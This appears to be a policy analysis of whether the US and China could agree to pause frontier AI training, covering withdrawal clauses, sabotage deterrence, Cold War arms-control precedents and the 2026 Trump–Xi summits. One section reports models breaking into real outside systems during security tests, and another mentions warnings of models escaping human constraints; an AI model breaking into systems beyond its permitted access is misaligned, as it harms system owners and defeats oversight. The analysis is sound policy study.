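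*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends requiring members to give four months' notice before withdrawing. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that is well behind until it acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data center for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when construction began could be training again by the time it was finished. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, required six months' notice, and its successor, New START, required three. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years. In a sample of 86 international agreements, 72 percent had a notice period longer than four months.

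If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because countries' use of such clauses has been controversial. MIRI estimates that the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China paused together, which suggests that four months is shorter than necessary at the beginning. Defense ministries would probably insist on a clause anyway. A general who has to promise never to train new models again, whatever the rival or a third country does, has a strong reason to keep a secret program as insurance.

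Finke would also end the agreement after five years unless the members accepted conditions for relaxing it or agreed to a two-year extension. Fixed dates reduce the follower's temptation, in Gan's model, to overtake the leader by training in secret. If the leader is due to restart in five months and the follower needs eight to catch up, secret training won't get the follower ahead in time. But AI developers who expected the pause to end could spend its last year buying chips and preparing data, and a restart date doesn't protect against secret training if governments keep postponing it.

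### The threat of sabotage

A country that discovers a breakout could attack the secret program instead of restarting its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the general idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. In their account, any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face sabotage by its rivals, from covert cyberattacks up to strikes on data centers. They consider such projects fairly easy to sabotage and think the AI superpowers are already in this position. Their scheme doesn't require a treaty, but the threat of sabotage could also deter states from violating one.

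*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise treats a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default. The threat alone might make countries restrain themselves. If it didn't, they could escalate in steps that include corrupting a rival's models and destroying its supply of chips. The paper draws a comparison with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defenses so that nuclear deterrence would keep working. An equivalent for AI might restrict data centers buried too deep to attack.

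Sabotage could be quicker than restarting, and the attacker wouldn't have to join a race it considered dangerous. But sabotage depends just as heavily on detection. The commentator Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent here, because a country that secretly builds a controllable superintelligence has already won and its rival can't retaliate. Sabotage would prevent this only if the rival found the program before it finished. Gan cites a warning by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. For example, better methods of distributed training would let a country spread a secret program over more and smaller targets.

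The threat could also escalate. If an agreement set clear limits on training, each side would at least know what might provoke an attack. Without such limits, Beijing might see an ordinary American training run as a bid for dominance, and Washington might see the resulting cyberattack as the start of a war.

Sabotage would be especially harmful to armed forces that depended on frozen models. Secret training might well take place in a classified data center that also ran the models analysts and commanders used. An attack on the center's power supply would stop the training and cut off those models. The country under attack would then have to decide, possibly within hours, whether its rival was enforcing the moratorium or disabling its command systems before an invasion.

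## Have military rivals restrained themselves before, and would they now?

Military rivals have stopped dangerous programs before, with and without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, and promised in 1991 to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. These three cases test the theory that a halt lasts when each side can catch cheating in time to respond.

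### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain kept testing. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva for seven weeks to study whether a country could hide a test. They concluded that roughly 170 monitoring posts on land could detect most explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from October 31, when treaty negotiations would begin, if the Soviets stopped too. The Soviets tested twice more in early November, and after that all three countries stopped testing.

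The two sides never built the monitoring posts, so each relied on its own instruments. Aircraft could pick up radioactive dust from a test in the atmosphere, but small underground tests were much harder to identify. In early 1959, American scientists reported that it was harder to distinguish these tests from earthquakes using seismographs than the Geneva experts had thought. The negotiators couldn't agree on how many visits inspectors could make to suspicious sites. In 1960 the Soviets offered three a year, and the United States wanted 20. Meanwhile, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out about 35 experiments that American officials didn't count as tests. In each, the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT.

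At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing and promised only to give notice first. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said he would not test unless the West did. In July 1961 he told his scientists to prepare a new series anyway. He announced the decision at the end of August, and the first bomb went off on September 1. The Soviets exploded more than 50 devices in about two months. The United States answered with a small underground test on September 15, but it took until late April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests.

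Khrushchev broke the moratorium publicly after 34 months, so it didn't end through undetected cheating. His advantage came from weeks of secret preparation, while the Americans had let their own readiness lapse. They took nearly eight months to respond fully. In Gan's main example, a country has 12 months to respond to a breakout. Losing eight of them to preparation would leave too little time for any agreement to work.

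The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect violations without entering the other's territory. It left underground testing legal, because the two sides still couldn't agree on inspections.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans members from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons but lets them keep germs for protective and other peaceful purposes. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

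The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug developer. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

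The United States protested but didn't restart its own program. Nixon's advisers had considered germs a poor weapon for a country with nuclear missiles, and Washington still held that view. The United States therefore kept to the ban for reasons that had little to do with Soviet behavior. A country can tolerate 17 years of cheating by a rival if it doesn't want the banned weapon itself.

The lack of inspections also encouraged cheating by making it harder to trust that the other side was complying. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still making biological weapons too. The United States had stopped, but had no accepted way to prove it. Negotiators worked through the 1990s on a protocol that would have added visits to laboratories. In 2001 the American government rejected the draft,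 arguing that it wouldn't catch cheaters and would expose secrets of American biodefense and industry. The conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe thus stopped inspections even for weapons the United States had already given up.

### The initiatives of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, but the American steps didn't depend on its answer. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts. By comparison, the two countries had just spent nine years negotiating START, their treaty on long-range weapons.

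Bush moved fast because the Soviet Union was falling apart, and he feared that warheads scattered across its republics might reach the wrong hands. The American weapons had also lost most of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance in Europe, dissolved. Each step made sense for the United States whatever Gorbachev did, so he could not have exploited it by cheating.

Neither side inspected the other's withdrawals. The American navy finished its part within a year. American officials have complained since the 2000s that Russia never finished its withdrawals, and they estimate that it still has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads. They can't show exactly how far it fell short, because nobody counted the weapons at the start. The initiatives still removed thousands of warheads from the field in a few months, which a treaty with full inspections could hardly have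 done so quickly.

### Where AI differs

Rivals have kept to arms limits without inspectors when each could detect violations itself or would lose little if the other cheated. Neither condition would hold at the start of a training moratorium. Unlike an atmospheric nuclear test, training releases no fallout that a rival could detect, and a data center training a new model looks much like one running an old model, just as a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. Armed forces also want better models far more than Nixon's generals wanted biological weapons, so a halt without inspectors would be riskier than any of the three Cold War cases.

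A late response could also matter more now than in 1961, when both superpowers already had enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so a few months of extra tests could not change the balance much. A stronger AI model can speed up work on its successor, which a bomb cannot do. A rival that answered eight months late might therefore face a larger gap than the one it first detected.

The test moratorium also bound a handful of state laboratories, which stopped when their governments told them to. Most frontier training takes place in companies that earn money from new releases. That makes a halt harder to impose at home but probably easier to see from abroad, because other countries would notice if a company stopped releasing models, though not if a secret military program stopped training them.

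### "No" to six months

The Pentagon gave its first clear public answer on a training pause on May 24, 2023, two months after the open letter calling for one. *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reports a speech that John Sherman, then the department's chief information officer, gave at an intelligence conference in St. Louis. Sherman said some people advocated "taking a knee for six months" and answered, "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community." He argued that a pause could hand leadership in AI to China or Russia.

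Sherman was defending more than the letter had asked anyone to give up, since hardly any military project could have reached its threshold, GPT-4. Demarest noted that the Pentagon had counted at least 685 AI projects by early 2021, and cited navigation and targeting for an army vehicle and maintenance planning as examples. Those projects could have continued through the six months. Sherman also spoke as if only Americans would stop, so his "No" is good evidence of how the Pentagon saw a pause by one country. Stanley's September 2026 remark about unilateral disarmament shows that this view has lasted. Neither man said what the department would do if China stopped too.

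### Three summits in 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the first meeting, the two governments were reportedly considering a dialogue on AI safety, according to Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. The Beijing summit led to a new body for negotiating tariff cuts, but the governments don't seem to have held formal talks on AI until the autumn.

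Those talks were part of the trade negotiations. On September 20 the Chinese negotiator He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for eight hours in New York, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this round the first dialogue on AI within the trade talks. Economic officials have been the most visible negotiators since then. Talks on limiting military AI training would need to include defense ministries.

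Huxiu connects the talks to a near miss at sea that CNN had reported two days earlier. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Neither government has linked the incident to the talks, so Huxiu is guessing at a connection from the dates. If CNN's account is right, the incident shows why the two countries might want a hotline even while they compete.

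The governments announced their results at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. Trump had just decided that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the American text describes a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text uses the term AI. The name doesn't limit the talks to systems that outperform humans at everything.

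| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | Next exchange "by November" | Next exchange "in November" |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Safety in general (November) | "Minimum guardrails", which Trump did not define | Closer coordination on security risks, with AI always under human control |
| Military decisions (November) | Humans always involved | Not mentioned |
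| Limits on training | None | None |

The incident channel has been agreed on but is mostly not yet in place. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it and what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that no public statement said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. In a case like the cargo ship's, a call between commanders might be quicker than one between treasuries.

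### No brakes for the leader

The day after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", and he compared the fear that AI could kill everyone to "hoaxes" such as global warming. He also rejected working with China on AI, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

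This argument leaves no obvious point at which a pause would become acceptable. A leader who won't stop because he is ahead would presumably also refuse if he fell behind, since stopping would then keep him there. Trump went further than Sherman, because his words apply to a mutual pause as well as a unilateral one. A mutual pause would preserve an American lead, at least while nobody cheated, but Trump evidently expects the lead to grow or bring some benefit if the race continues.

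Trump softened his tone in Shenzhen without changing the policy. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC he and Xi both favored at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what these would be. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to hold the technology back. Three days earlier, his administration had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

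### Did the dialogue meet?

In a November 10 speech covered in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, a list of participants or a document. On November 24, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

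The September talks in New York therefore remain the only confirmed round. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or both governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Either way, the dialogue has produced no shared test, staffed hotline or definition of an incident that outsiders can examine.

### Human control over military decisions

The most concrete claim about Shenzhen came afterwards from Bessent, who told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times, but doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans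 in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent also described it in two ways that would have different effects. The first version involves humans in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the second says no "major military operation" starts without a human. If a general orders an attack and a hundred drones then choose their own targets, the second version permits this because a human launched the operation, but the first probably doesn't. The Pentagon could easily accept the second version, because its own policy has required human judgment over the use of force since 2012. The first might restrict the later stages of Agent Network, the Pentagon's battle-management project.

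The understanding extends one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a non-binding plan for responsible military AI, but China had declined. If Bessent's account is accurate, Beijing has since become somewhat more willing to accept limits on the use of AI in war.

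Neither China nor the United States has moved toward limiting training. A rule on military use and a limit on training restrict different things. Both countries could keep a human in every decision and still train models a hundred times as large, or freeze training and let the frozen models choose targets unsupervised. Checking compliance with one rule also wouldn't verify the other. An inspector who counts chips learns nothing about who approved a strike, and an officer who approves one in two seconds may satisfy the rule on paper without having judged anything. Agreement on human control shows that the two leaders can discuss military AI, but it didn't require either of them to give up a model.

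### The Chinese position

Chinese officials talk about danger more readily than Trump does. Asked in September about the American term "super intelligence", the Foreign Ministry said it respected the wording and that countries should seek consensus as the technology developed, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). A commentary on the state-run site China Economic Net, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), welcomed the dialogue as a way to prevent misuse, keep systems controllable and reduce misjudgment. But it warned that technology and trade barriers would slow AI development in both countries, and it presented continued progress as the goal without mentioning a pause.

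In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) appeared in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on LessWrong. The party would be unlikely to print such a warning there if its leaders thought the danger absurd, and the essay gives Beijing grounds to ask for limits later. But it isn't a negotiating offer, and no Chinese official appears to have offered to limit Chinese training so far.

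Little is known about what China's armed forces think of a training pause. The military's news site carried the Foreign Ministry's remarks about terminology, but those reflect the diplomats' view. Bresnick's review of Chinese journals found defense experts who doubted that commanders could trust AI systems, but such doubts could as easily lead an army to want better models as fewer models. McGuire writes that leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" through which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. If officers apply the same reasoning to AI, they would see a freeze proposed by the leading country as an attempt to keep China second. But the strategists were writing about arms control in general, and the Chinese military seems to have made no public statement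 on a training pause.

### Models that broke into real systems

During the summer, several companies disclosed that their models had attacked real computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

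Officials took up the subject soon afterwards. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported on September 21 that the planned dialogue was meant to reach a common view of major risks, such as runaway agents, and to include an emergency hotline. In November Bessent wanted to compare methods for testing models before release. Qiushi's warning about models escaping constraints came the same month. The timing suggests the incidents helped put loss of control on the agenda, although neither government has said so.

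These disclosures didn't change anyone's position on training. Trump made his remark about hoaxes after them. On October 2, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, so he answered public concern with a promise from industry. There is a reasonable case for treating the incidents separately from training, because the models involved were already trained. A moratorium would have left them running, and a badly configured test could still have connected them to the internet. The incidents support a moratorium for people who expect the next models to be harder to contain, but officials in Washington have so far drawn the narrower lesson about testing and alerts.

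### Bad faith, or an opening?

McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith. His best evidence is the two governments' 2024 dialogue. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts to describe the greatest shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls. He concludes that Beijing fears falling further behind more than it fears dangerous models, and that it sees safety talks as a way to obtain technology. He also argues that China has never had a shock like the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, which was followed within nine months by the first American–Soviet hotline and the 1963 test ban.

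The United States and the Soviet Union observed a nuclear test moratorium for 34 months before the Cuban missile crisis, which counts against McGuire's claim that their nuclear negotiations had achieved nothing substantive by then. Both countries also signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on the continent and allowed members to inspect each other's bases. China has announced no nuclear test since July 1996, when it began a moratorium that no inspector enforces, although American officials have accused it of small secret tests.

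His remedy is to combine a dialogue limited to safety with "maximum pressure". He estimates that export controls without loopholes could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks China would then want talks because it would fear American models, and would be more likely to comply because stronger American AI would help to expose cheating. This part of the argument has some support in theory, since a longer lead gives the leader more time to respond to a follower's breakout. But it doesn't explain why the leader would then agree to stop. Trump already gives a lead of several months as his reason for refusing, and a lead of two years would presumably make him even less willing.

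Events since May have tested his argument a little. According to Huxiu, Greer kept chip controls out of the September talks, and American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models less than two weeks earlier. China took part anyway, which is hard to explain if its only purpose was to complain about chips. It also went ahead with the Shenzhen summit right after the new restrictions in November. But nothing it has agreed to would slow any Chinese training run, so McGuire could fairly reply that its good faith remains untested. American good faith is untested too, and a Chinese official who had read Trump's remarks about brakes would have good reason to think that Washington wanted talks without limits on itself.

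The pressure may also be weakening. McGuire argues that Chinese companies depend heavily on American computing power and estimates that China will make only about 2 percent as much as American firms this year. Yet Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the H200 chips that Nvidia is still allowed to sell them, because they were trying to build their own, though he thinks they are many years behind. If he is wrong, the United States would lose its main means of pressure before using it to get an agreement.

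Those who think the US and China could agree on AI mostly expect something smaller than a pause. Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers neither to count on the two leaders nor to rule them out. Analysts cited by CBS News found no breakthrough in Washington but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next address what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would apply to new models without stopping their training, so each government could accept them without first deciding who is ahead.

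The work of the Geneva experts in 1958 offers some support for this approach. They agreed on methods of detection before their governments stopped testing. Their estimate was too optimistic, but it gave the leaders something definite to negotiate about. While both countries continue training, American and Chinese specialists could work out how to recognize a large training run, as IFP has recommended. That work would be useful only if it started well before anyone wanted a pause, and the dialogue has no public plan for it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and they still have tariff cuts and the trade truce to settle.
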